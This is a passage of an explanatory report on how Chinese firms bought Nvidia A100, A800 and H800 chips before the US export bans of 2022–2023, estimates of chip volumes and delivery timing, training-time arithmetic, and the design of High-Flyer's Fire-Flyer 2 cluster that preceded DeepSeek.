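# How fast Chinese AI labs turned Nvidia chips bought before the export bans into frontier models

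## Which chips could Chinese labs buy, and what does it take to turn chips into a model?

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train large models. These chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), do many simple calculations at once, and training a language model consists mostly of such calculations. Between 2021 and October 2023, Chinese technology companies bought large numbers of Nvidia's GPUs while the US government banned exports of one type after another to China. Some of these companies then used the chips to train language models. The best known of these models is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, fourteen months after Nvidia could last legally ship the chips used to train it to China.

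How long Chinese labs took to turn chips into models, and why, matters to US officials, who repeatedly have to decide whether to allow another batch of chips to be sold. If a lab can turn a delivery into a competitive model within a few months, the sale has its effects almost at once, but if that takes two years, policy can change and a new generation of chips can come out in the meantime. The Chinese purchases are a useful test because the export rules set the earliest and latest dates on which labs could have bought each chip.

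Four chips matter most. The A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022 were Nvidia's leading training chips. The A800 and H800 were versions of them that Nvidia made for China, with slower interconnect, meaning the links that carry data between chips. "Pre-control chips" are the ones that Chinese companies bought while it was still legal: A100s from before the restrictions of 2022, and A800s and H800s from before October 2023. (The H20 and H200, which Nvidia sold to China under later rules, belong to a later part of the story.)

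### The 2022 restrictions and the A800

Nvidia (2020) was listing servers with four or eight A100s by August 2020, and for two years Chinese companies could buy the chip much as anyone else could. From 26 August 2022, Nvidia needed a licence to send the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, as ITPro reported in *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. The order came in a letter to Nvidia. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *Trade Matters* (2022), identified it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rarely uses and can issue without publishing a rule.

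The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched or beat the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could still export chips that fell short on either measure.

Six weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that set a numerical threshold for each measure. Under its chip provisions, which took effect on 21 October, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both thresholds. The first was a total interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, counting all of the chip's links except those to its memory. The second was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per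 second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. The Bureau would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial, so most buyers could not get a chip that needed a licence.

According to Nvidia's data sheet, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. That put it 4% above the processing-power threshold and exactly at the interconnect threshold, so the Bureau very likely had the A100 in mind when it set them.

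A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. A training cluster (many chips on a fast network, working on one model) therefore needs both fast arithmetic and fast links. The rule covered only chips that had both, apparently because a chip with just one looks much less threatening and has plenty of ordinary commercial uses. The rule's weakness was that it let Nvidia choose which of the two to cut, and a lab can tolerate slower links far more easily than slower arithmetic.

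Nvidia had already chosen a slower link. On 7 November, it confirmed that it was offering a chip called the A800 in China (Lee, 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). A Chinese distributor's specifications showed that the link speed had dropped from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, because the rule also covered any chip that a customer could reprogram to go faster. The A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Even if Nvidia meant its fiscal quarter, which ran to the end of October, it had a replacement in production within about nine weeks of the August letter.

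The replacement was nearly the same product. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a guide for the server maker's sales staff, lists the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip link, as the "only difference" between the A100 and the A800. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the slower links were a clear downgrade for a data centre where thousands of chips work together. They were, but the downgrade affected only traffic inside each server, where NVLink joins the chips. Data going from one server to another leaves through network cards, which connect to the chip by a separate and much slower route called PCIe, and that route runs at 64 gigabytes per second on both chips.

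Even legal chips could not be sold to every buyer. The October rule separately controlled parts for Chinese supercomputers and tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on a US blacklist. But a commercial AI company with no connection to those supercomputers or organisations could order the chips.

### The H800 and the rule of October 2023

The H100 was never legally on sale in China, because the August letter arrived before the chip did. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* directs customers in China, Hong Kong and Macau to the H800 instead. Nvidia announced the H800 on 21 March 2023. The cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it by then, as Nellis and Lee (2023) reported in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, so deliveries must have begun earlier.

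In the version made for large training servers, the H800 has a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Nvidia would not tell reporters how the two chips differed, but a source in the Chinese chip industry said the H800's link speed was about half the H100's, which roughly matches those figures. Press accounts then gave different numbers. Tom's Hardware reported 300 gigabytes per second, which is half the 600 of the H100 sold as a plug-in card.

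| Chip | Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Interconnect inside a server (gigabytes per second) | When Nvidia could ship it to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2020 to 26 August 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | Late 2022 to 23 October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | Never |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | Early 2023 to 23 October 2023 |

Nvidia's data sheet for the A800 workstation card gives a peak of 623.8 trillion operations per second, twice the number in the table. The card can reach that speed only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros that it can skip, a feature called sparsity. The export rules and most estimates of training time leave out sparsity.

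The table also shows fairly clearly why Nvidia slowed the links and left the arithmetic alone. The H100 scores about 15,800 on the Bureau's measure, more than three times the limit of 4,800. To get under the limit by slowing the arithmetic, Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's speed by about 70%, making it no faster than an A100. Slowing the links let Nvidia sell Chinese customers the full arithmetic speed of its best chip. Slower links limited the H800 more than the A800, though. An H100 can do about 1.1 trillion operations per second for every gigabyte per second of link speed, and an H800 about 2.5 trillion, so the H800's arithmetic units are much more likely to sit idle while data arrives.

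The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap a year after opening it. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), its press release of 17 October, announced that interconnect would no longer count. Processing power alone would be enough to restrict a chip, at the old limit of 4,800. This change covered the A800, which has the A100's arithmetic and therefore its score of 4,992. The Bureau also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, for chips that score at least 1,600. Officials said that this test would capture the A800 and H800, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, though the A800 was already over the processing limit. The density test addressed the next workaround, in which a buyer wires together a larger number of smaller chips. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to the foreign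 subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so that a buyer could not avoid it by taking delivery in another country.

On the same day, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered all four chips in the table and would take effect thirty days after publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew that buyers could use such a gap to stock up. In the text of the new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it answered a request for longer notice periods by pointing out that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese users time to stockpile supercomputer parts. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the mid-November deadline.

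Nvidia did not get the month, because on 23 October the government told it that the requirement applied immediately to data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more, according to the company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. Nvidia made the notice public the next day, and on 26 October Lenovo Press marked the A800 as withdrawn. The A800 had been on open sale for a little under a year and the H800 for about seven months.

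### From delivery to release

Chips must be installed before they can train a model. The training run is only one of several stages between ordering chips and finishing a model, though it gets most of the attention.

The first step in turning chips into a model is getting them delivered. Nvidia sells much of its output through server makers and distributors. Lee reported that Inspur and H3C, two large Chinese server makers, were among those offering machines with the A800 in November 2022. Nvidia may therefore record a chip as sold some time before it reaches the lab that will use it, and a large order usually arrives in batches.

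Then the servers need electricity, cooling and a network. An A100 in a training server draws up to 400 watts, according to Nvidia's data sheet, so ten thousand of them draw up to 4 megawatts, not counting the rest of each server or the cooling. At eight chips to a server, they fill 1,250 servers, which technicians have to cable into a network fast enough for any chip to exchange data with any other. A company with an empty, powered hall gets through this stage quickly, but one that has to put up the building first may well spend longer on construction than on training.

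Next, engineers test the cluster. The chips in a training run work in step, each finishing its share of a calculation before they all combine their results and move on. One slow chip or bad cable holds up the rest. Failures are also routine at this size. If each chip broke down once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours. Engineers therefore save copies of the half-trained model at intervals and restart from the latest one after a failure. They need this process to work reliably before they start a run that takes months.

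The lab should then run small experiments. Researchers train many small models to choose the network design, the mix of text and the training settings, then extrapolate from the results to the full-size model. This stage varies more between labs than any other. A team that has built language models before can do much of the work on older chips while the new ones are on order, so the experiments add almost no time. A team new to language models has to start from scratch when the cluster is switched on.

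Pre-training comes next, in which the model learns from a large body of text. It may take from a few weeks to several months and uses most of the cluster. Post-training turns the result into something people can use. The lab trains the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems where a computer can check the solution. This has usually taken much less computing than pre-training, but a good deal of staff time. The lab then tests the model and releases it.

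The stages overlap, and a lab may repeat some of them. A company that bought its chips to recommend videos or trade shares may also own a working cluster for a year before starting on a language model, and that delay has little to do with hardware.

### How long a training run takes

Pre-training is the one stage whose length anyone can estimate from outside, because it comes down to a division:

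run time = total operations / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

As a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on about 17 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 10^25 operations. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Only the parameters in that part count, which can greatly reduce the number of operations.

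Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory, for results from other chips, and for engineers to restart the run after a failure.

A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 93 days on 10,000 A100s at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so the cluster performs 10,000 × 312 trillion × 0.4, or about 1.25 × 10^18 operations per second, and finishes the run in about 8 million seconds. With 2,000 chips, the same run would take five times as long, or about 464 days.

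Both runs use about 22 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). But few labs would commit to a fifteen-month run, because better methods and chips would overtake it before it finished. A lab with 2,000 A100s is more likely to spend three months on a model that needs a fifth of the computing. So the size of a lab's cluster affects how good a model it attempts at least as much as it affects how long training takes.

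The estimate is sensitive to utilisation, which outsiders often have to guess. The run on 10,000 chips takes 124 days at 30% utilisation and 74 days at 50%. The type of chip matters more. At the same 40%, 10,000 H800s would finish in about 29 days and 2,000 in about 146, although 40% is harder to sustain on the H800 because its links to other chips are slow relative to its computing speed.

The penalty can be estimated roughly. Suppose an A100 cluster spends a tenth of its time waiting for transfers inside the servers. Those transfers take 1.5 times as long on A800s, so the whole run takes 5% longer, and the 93 days become about 98. If an H100 cluster also spends a tenth of its time waiting, the transfers take 2.25 times as long on H800s, and the run takes 12.5% longer. The true penalty depends on how the engineers divide up the model and how much of the data transfer they can schedule during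 the arithmetic, which takes skill and effort. Still, an extra week or two is not much for a restriction that was supposed to keep China from training advanced models. Because the 2022 interconnect limit left the chips' arithmetic speed unchanged, it would have had to increase the waiting time enormously to compensate.

The formula gives a minimum for the final training run only. It leaves out the experiments before that run and any runs the lab abandons.

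### Measuring the delay

There are at least two sensible ways to measure how long it took to get from chips to a model. The first-model lag is the time from the arrival of the chips to the first released language model trained on them. The near-frontier lag is the time from their arrival to the first model trained on them that came close to the best at the time.

The first-model lag and the near-frontier lag can be very far apart. A lab can train a small model on a few hundred chips and publish it within weeks, so a short first-model lag is little evidence of what the lab can do. The near-frontier lag is more relevant to policy but harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as close. The label "frontier model" can be checked only if it comes with a specific comparison, such as six months behind the leader or within a few points of it on a given test.

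Choosing a start date for the lag is as hard as choosing an end date. A lab might order chips in January 2023, receive them in July, put its cluster into service in October and release a model in July 2024. The lag is then eighteen months from the order, twelve from delivery and nine from the day the cluster came into service. If the order arrives in batches over half a year, the delivery date alone is uncertain by six months.

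Both lags start when the chips arrive, because delivery is the more useful starting date for export policy. A government can still stop a chip at the border, and the time then spent on power, cabling and testing is part of the delay it wants to measure. Starting from the order date would mostly add the time spent on Nvidia's waiting list. For comparing the skill of two research teams, the day the cluster started working is probably a better starting date, since researchers aren't responsible for a late electrical transformer.

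Companies seldom publish delivery dates, but the export rules help show when chips could have shipped. Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and had to stop shipping it on 23 October. If a Chinese model released at the end of December 2024 was trained on H800s, those chips had left Nvidia between fourteen and twenty-one months earlier, or slightly more if they were among the first deliveries to the cloud companies. Smuggled or resold chips could be an exception. The A100 had a two-year export window, so its export dates give a much wider range, and dating those chips more closely requires evidence about particular clusters.

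## How many chips did Chinese companies buy, and when did they arrive?

Chinese companies probably received between 200,000 and 300,000 A800s and H800s in the year or so when Nvidia could legally sell them. They also had an uncertain number of A100s, perhaps 100,000 or more from 2022 alone. Nobody has published a count, so the best estimates start from Nvidia's revenue. Press reports of orders and analysts' figures for particular companies offer a partial check. Much of the computing power came late, with about half of it leaving Nvidia after the middle of July 2023.

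### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia billed customers in China and Hong Kong $8.36 billion in the nine months to 29 October 2023. Almost half of that, $4.03 billion, came in the last three months. A later filing, republished on the site CapEdge, gives $2.74 billion for the quarter to July, which leaves $1.59 billion for the quarter to April. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, includes the preceding quarter as well and puts the total for the year above $9 billion.

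The $9 billion includes gaming cards and other products as well as AI chips. It may also leave out some AI chips that ended up in China, because Nvidia records revenue by where it sends the bill. If a Chinese company bought servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia may have recorded the chips inside them as sales to Taiwan.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in November 2023 that sales of products that now needed a licence to China and the other places under the new rule had made up 20–25% of data-centre revenue for several quarters, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. The other places included Vietnam and parts of the Middle East, so China's share was presumably a little lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, uses 19% for China.

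### From revenue to chips

With a few assumptions, anyone can turn these percentages into a number of chips:

chips = data-centre revenue × China's share × share that is not networking / average price

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*, and $29.1 billion in the next nine months. China's 19% share of the combined $32.7 billion comes to $6.2 billion. Roughly 18% of data-centre revenue at the time came from cables, switches and other networking equipment. Subtracting that leaves $5.1 billion for chips and servers, about 55% of everything Nvidia billed to China over the year.

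The price is harder to pin down. Epoch AI collected press and analyst reports and settled on $10,000–15,000 for an A800 and $25,000–35,000 for an H800. If Chinese companies bought equal numbers of the two, at $12,000 and $30,000, the average price was $21,000 and they bought about 243,000 chips. The result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Estimated number of A800s and H800s |
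|---|---|
| Equal numbers, at $12,000 and $30,000 | 243,000 |
| Lowest prices ($10,000 and $25,000) | 291,000 |
| Highest prices ($15,000 and $35,000) | 204,000 |
| Two A800s for every H800 | 283,000 |
| Two H800s for every A800 | 212,000 |
| China's share 25%, none of it networking | 390,000 |

The figure in the last row is probably too high. It implies that $8.2 billion of the $9 billion or so was for AI chips, leaving very little for a year of gaming cards in one of the world's largest gaming markets. It could be right only if Nvidia billed many of China's AI chips to other countries.

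Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. The total is very close to 243,000, but it doesn't independently confirm that figure, since both calculations use the same revenue and prices. Epoch AI's error margins are also probably too narrow. Its 90% interval for H800s in the third quarter of 2023 is 46,000 to 70,000, only slightly wider than uncertainty about the price alone would make it, so it seems to include little allowance for error in China's share.

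The estimate for A100s is rougher. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 of them worldwide between February 2022 and the letter in late August that stopped sales to China. China had accounted for as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Fortune (2024). If Chinese companies also bought 20–25% of the A100s, that would be 100,000 to 125,000 chips. This excludes what they bought in the chip's first year and a half, because Epoch AI's figures begin in 2022.

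By mid-2022, five Chinese companies each had at least 10,000 Nvidia A100s, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Four were large technology companies, and the fifth was High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek.

Chip counts can mislead because an H800 does arithmetic more than three times as fast as an A800. Epoch AI estimates that the quarter of a million A800s and H800s from before the ban had a combined peak speed equal to about 155,000 H100s, with the H800s supplying three quarters of it. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Chinese buyers legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips in 2024. Nearly all of those must have been H20s, the much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Epoch AI puts the 2024 H20s at the equivalent of about 144,000 H100s, so their total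 peak speed was slightly lower than that of the A800s and H800s.

### What the large companies ordered and what they received

Press reports from 2023 often give the impression that Chinese companies had already received the chips they ordered. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, the orders began in earnest after the Spring Festival in late January. By June, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that year, and another company with a cloud business had ordered at least 1 billion yuan's worth (about $140 million), according to the same report (summarised in English by TechNode, 2023).

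LatePost's source also said that ByteDance had 100,000 A100s and H800s, but Pandaily's *ByteDance and Alibaba Place Massive GPU Orders with NVIDIA* makes clear that this number included chips Nvidia had yet to deliver. It must also include purchases from earlier years, because $1 billion would buy only about 33,000 H800s at $30,000 each. Nvidia had also stopped selling A100s to China in August 2022, as Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) noted.

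LatePost added that ByteDance's orders came close to Nvidia's sales of commercial GPUs in the whole of China in 2022. This is hard to believe, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15 billion in the year to January 2023, and only 7% of that would have had to come from China for sales there to reach $1 billion. LatePost may have counted only some of Nvidia's sales.

The Financial Times published the most detailed account of the orders on 9 August 2023. It reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, to be delivered that year, and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. ByteDance alone was waiting for almost 70,000 A800s, worth about $700 million, to be delivered in 2024. It already had at least 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to two employees quoted in Today in the Markets' reprint of the article, *China’s internet giants order $5bn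 of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions*.

The order for 100,000 A800s fits the revenue estimates fairly well, even though the two come from quite different methods. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 93,000 A800s went to China in 2023. The four buyers can't have received more than the whole country did, so either Epoch AI's number is a little low or Nvidia had not delivered the whole order when sales stopped in October.

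The same article reported that most of China's internet giants had started 2023 with fewer than a few thousand chips suitable for training large language models. Yet four of them each owned 10,000 A100s in mid-2022. Most likely, the companies were already using most of their A100s to recommend videos and products, or renting them to cloud customers, and the employees who spoke to the newspaper counted only the chips their own teams could get.

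Most of the chips ordered for 2024 never arrived. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by the end of October 2023 Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024. These orders probably included the $4 billion that the Financial Times had reported in August, so adding the two figures would count some orders twice. Nvidia had delivered its 2023 orders by then, but the U.S. government had given it only six days after the new rule to ship any of the 2024 chips early.

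Nvidia's financial quarter ended on 29 October, so the $4.03 billion it billed to China that quarter includes three months of ordinary deliveries as well as any chips it rushed out in those six days. In the next quarter, China's share of data-centre revenue fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage", according to Fortune. Five per cent of that quarter's $18.4 billion is about $0.9 billion, and Nvidia could not have earned it from A800s or H800s without a licence. Nvidia can therefore have delivered less than half of the $5 billion before the ban, unless it shipped more in a week than it normally did in a quarter.

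### How much did each company have?

The best evidence is for Tencent. The market research firm Omdia estimated that it bought about 50,000 H100-class chips, as many as Google, Amazon or Oracle each bought. APH Networks' *Nvidia Reportedly Sold 500,000 H100 AI GPUs in Q3 Alone* appears to be wrong in giving this as the figure for a single quarter. Tencent would have had to take nearly all of the 57,000 H800s that Epoch AI estimates went to China in the third quarter of 2023. The article's total of 500,000 H100s, at $25,000 or more each, would also have made up almost all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, leaving nothing for A100s, A800s or most of the networking equipment.

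The number is much more plausible as a total for the year, which would mean Tencent had a bit over 40% of China's H800s. Chip experts and AI practitioners who saw Omdia's breakdown by customer thought it looked "directionally accurate", according to *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs* (Palazzolo, 2023).

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November 2023 that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China because it had been the first to order the H800. Bloomberg reported that the stock would be enough for at least another couple of generations of Hunyuan, Tencent's language model. Toh pointed out in *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* that Lau didn't say when the company had bought the chips.

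"A couple of generations" is a vague measure of time, and Lau had a reason to reassure investors. Training doesn't use chips up, but a company can run short of them when its next model needs more computing than they can supply in a reasonable time, or when customers want the same chips. Lau expected customer demand to become a problem first, saying that the restrictions would eventually affect Tencent's cloud business and that the company would have to use its chips more efficiently and look for Chinese alternatives (The Jakarta Post (2023)).

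The available figures for the other companies are mostly market shares. The research firm TrendForce estimated that in 2022 ByteDance bought 6.2% of the world's AI servers, Tencent 2.3%, and Alibaba and Baidu 1.5% each, for a total of 11.5%, as TechPowerUp reported. TrendForce (2023) estimated the four companies' combined share of shipments at about 6.3% for 2023 and expected it to fall below 4% in 2024.

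The four companies' spending may still have risen as their share fell, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled between its 2023 and 2024 financial years, from $15 billion to $47.5 billion. If they had the same share of Nvidia's revenue as of the server market, their spending rose from about $1.7 billion to $3 billion. These figures are rough, because TrendForce may have defined the market differently in the two years. The $3 billion is about half of China's estimated $6.2 billion. The rest presumably came from smaller cloud companies, start-ups, telecoms operators and dealers, whose purchases we know much less about.

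### Prices and queues in mid-2023

Large customers were paying about $10,000 for an A800, going by the orders that the Financial Times described. Dealers charged more. *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (Li, 2023) reports that in the first half of July 2023 one dealer was asking just over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) per chip for large orders and at least 110,000 yuan for small ones. The price had risen 20–30% in about a week.

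The immediate cause was a Wall Street Journal report in late June that the US government was considering banning the A800. Dealers who expected a ban had good reason to hold on to their chips. By late July, Chinese distributors were reportedly asking 250,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $35,000 to $69,000) for an A800 or H800. Prices that high were surely not typical, and Epoch AI discounts the top of the range for the H800. But if large customers paid more than Epoch AI assumes, the same revenue corresponds to fewer chips.

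According to a Tencent Tech News report that Li cites, chips were so scarce worldwide that even China's largest internet companies had to rely on their existing relationships with Nvidia, not just money, to get them early. An industry insider told the outlet that negotiating with Nvidia's China office was very different from talking directly to chief executive Jensen Huang. Start-ups lacked these connections but could rent chips, so the company that trained a model had not always bought the chips it used. Alibaba Cloud had received thousands of H800s by August 2023, and many customers had already asked to use them to build their own versions of ChatGPT.

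Waiting times were long, although nobody seems to have published an average. Nvidia said in response to the August report that internet companies often order many months ahead (Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). A company that ordered by 9 August 2023 for delivery in 2024 expected to wait about five to sixteen months.

### When the chips arrived

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show the timing most clearly. The last column of the table below gives the chips' combined peak arithmetic speed, counting each A800 as a little under a third of an H800.

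| Quarter | A800s shipped | H800s shipped | Share of total computing power shipped by end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2022 | 28,000 | 0 | 6% |
| January–March 2023 | 29,000 | 7,000 | 16% |
| April–June 2023 | 26,000 | 32,000 | 43% |
| July–September 2023 | 28,000 | 57,000 | 85% |
| October–December 2023 | 9,000 | 20,000 | 100% |

Epoch AI estimated these numbers from revenue rather than tracking shipments. Nvidia's financial quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spread the revenue across calendar quarters. The last row mostly reflects October. The general pattern is probably right, because Nvidia's revenue from China also rose steeply through 2023.

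A800s could arrive quickly because Nvidia did not have to design or manufacture a new chip. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia made them from A100s by blowing fuses built into the chip, which permanently slowed the links between chips. The H800 needed some re-engineering and came later. Epoch AI dates the first H800 shipments to late 2022, while LatePost's source said production began only in March 2023. Either way, very few H800s can have reached China before April 2023.

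US officials could have stopped most of these shipments. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew internally by December 2022 that sales of the A800 and H800 were undermining its policy, but the new rule came ten months later. According to Epoch AI's figures, 94% of the computing power shipped after the end of 2022.

Nvidia's last shipment was not quite the end of the inflow. TrendForce expected Chinese companies to go on buying A800s and H800s from existing inventories after the ban, so a chip that left Nvidia in October 2023 might have reached a lab in 2024. (Smuggled chips are a separate matter. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023.)

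Because the chips arrived over several months, the lag between chips and models has no single start date. Suppose a company receives 1,000 H800s at the end of each month from April to September 2023 and releases a model at the end of June 2024. The lag is fourteen months from the first batch and nine from the last. If the training run used 2,000 chips, it could have started once the second batch arrived, so it is sensible to count from then, which gives thirteen months. If the run needed all 6,000, the lag is nine months. Measuring the lag properly therefore requires knowing how many chips the run used and when the company had that many.

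Nvidia had shipped half of China's H800s by about the end of July 2023, so a model trained on typical H800s and released at the end of December 2024 would have come out about seventeen months after its chips shipped. But a company at the front of the queue, as Tencent says it was, would have received its chips several months earlier than one that bought in the rush before the ban.

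## Why did 10,000 A100s bought by 2021 yield no large language model until 2023?

The hedge fund High-Flyer started building a large cluster of A100s in 2021 and had it running at close to capacity by February 2022. But it didn't set out to build a large language model until ChatGPT became popular. DeepSeek, the company it founded to work on language models, released its first model about eleven months later, in November 2023.

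### When did High-Flyer get its chips?

High-Flyer, which Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015, uses computer models to trade shares. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) quotes Liang as saying that the fund went from a single GPU to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. Its first large cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. If High-Flyer bought those GPUs in 2019, they can't have been A100s, because Nvidia launched that chip in 2020.

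Fire-Flyer 2 had about 10,000 A100s and cost about 1 billion yuan, or roughly $15,000 per chip with all other costs included. Press accounts give different dates for the purchases. One profile of Liang in Fortune (2025) reports that High-Flyer began acquiring Nvidia systems in 2019, while another in Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that Liang began buying thousands of GPUs in 2021. The two profiles are probably describing different clusters.

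In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, DeepSeek's own paper on Fire-Flyer 2, An, Bi and colleagues (2024) date the cluster's construction to 2021, the same year Liang gives for the investment. They also thank colleagues for four years of designing, building and operating it, so planning probably began in 2020.

High-Flyer may not have had all 10,000 chips in 2021, though. One count from 2022 gives 5,000 A100s in 625 servers. The finished cluster has two network zones with about 600 GPU servers each, so High-Flyer may well have built one zone before the other. It had at least 10,000 chips by mid-2022, according to the Financial Times report that CSIS cites.

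### What did the chips do before DeepSeek?

High-Flyer's *Empowered, Inspired and Enabled by AI*, a web page advertising the cluster, reports 96% cluster use and 85% GPU use in February 2022, so the chips were clearly not idle. The GPU figure probably means that the GPUs were running something 85% of the time, which is much easier to achieve than 85% of their peak arithmetic speed.

The page's examples of work for the cluster include LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences such as prices, and BERT-Large, a Google language model from 2018. BERT-Large has about 340 million parameters and analyses text but isn't designed to write it. High-Flyer's researchers also built *OpenCastKit*, a weather forecasting system whose code repository dates to June 2022, according to the software index ecosyste.ms.

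Oddly for a hedge fund, Liang's firm spent a billion yuan on a computer and used some of its capacity to forecast typhoons. Liang told Yu that a few cards would have been enough for investing alone, and that the firm bought so many mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared it to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

Liang also said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had made it clear that progress would take a lot of computing power. According to Fortune, one of his business partners remembered him talking about a 10,000-chip cluster "to train his own models", but those could have been models of any kind. Liang gave his interview in May 2023, when he was recruiting for DeepSeek and had good reason to want to seem far-sighted. The cluster's design is better evidence of what High-Flyer planned to train on it.

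### A cluster designed for small models

High-Flyer saved money by using the plug-in version of the A100, which connects to the rest of the server through PCIe. Nvidia's own server, the DGX-A100, uses a different version and joins all eight chips with NVLink. An and colleagues compare the two:

| | High-Flyer's server | Nvidia's DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| A100s | 8 | 8 |
| Measured 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
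| Direct links between chips | None at first | 600 gigabytes per second among all eight |
| Network cards (200 gigabits per second each) | 1 | 9 |
| Power use (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Relative price | 60% | 100% |

High-Flyer's server therefore had about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's for 60% of the price. The network was cheaper still, using 122 switches instead of the 1,320 needed to connect 10,000 chips in Nvidia's recommended way. High-Flyer needed fewer switches partly because each server had just one network card, and partly because it split the cluster into two zones with only a few links between them. The scheduling software allowed at most one job at a time to run across both zones. Including the network, the cluster cost about half as much as one built from Nvidia's servers.

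The disadvantage was slow communication between GPUs. When a model fits on one GPU, engineers usually give every GPU a full copy and a different batch of data. Each GPU calculates how its copy should change, and all the GPUs must average these changes before the next step. Nvidia's standard software for this averaging performed poorly on High-Flyer's servers, largely because their AMD processors lacked a feature that speeds up transfers between GPUs and network cards.

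High-Flyer's engineers wrote their own software, HFReduce. It copies the corrections from the eight GPUs to the server's main memory, where the ordinary processor adds them up, combines the total with those from other servers, and sends the result back to the GPUs. This uses about half as much PCIe capacity as Nvidia's method, and the GPUs can keep calculating in the meantime. In tests on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce averaged data at 6.3–8.1 gigabytes per second, compared with 1.6–4.8 for Nvidia's software. Training VGG16, an image recognition model, took half as long.

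This design made sense for models with fewer than a billion parameters, which An and colleagues say included many of the popular models at the time. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter, its correction and some running averages. A billion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 gigabytes, which fits on an A100 with 40 gigabytes. Its corrections take up 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and HFReduce can average them in about 0.3 seconds, much of it while the GPUs are doing other work.

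By the same rule, a model with 33 billion parameters needs 528 gigabytes of memory. That takes at least 14 A100s, more than one server has, so engineers have to split the model itself across chips, which must then keep exchanging partial results. Inside High-Flyer's servers, these results had to travel over PCIe, at about a ninth of the speed of NVLink. Between servers, eight chips shared a network card that carries 25 gigabytes per second, or about 3 gigabytes per second per chip.

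### Adapting the cluster

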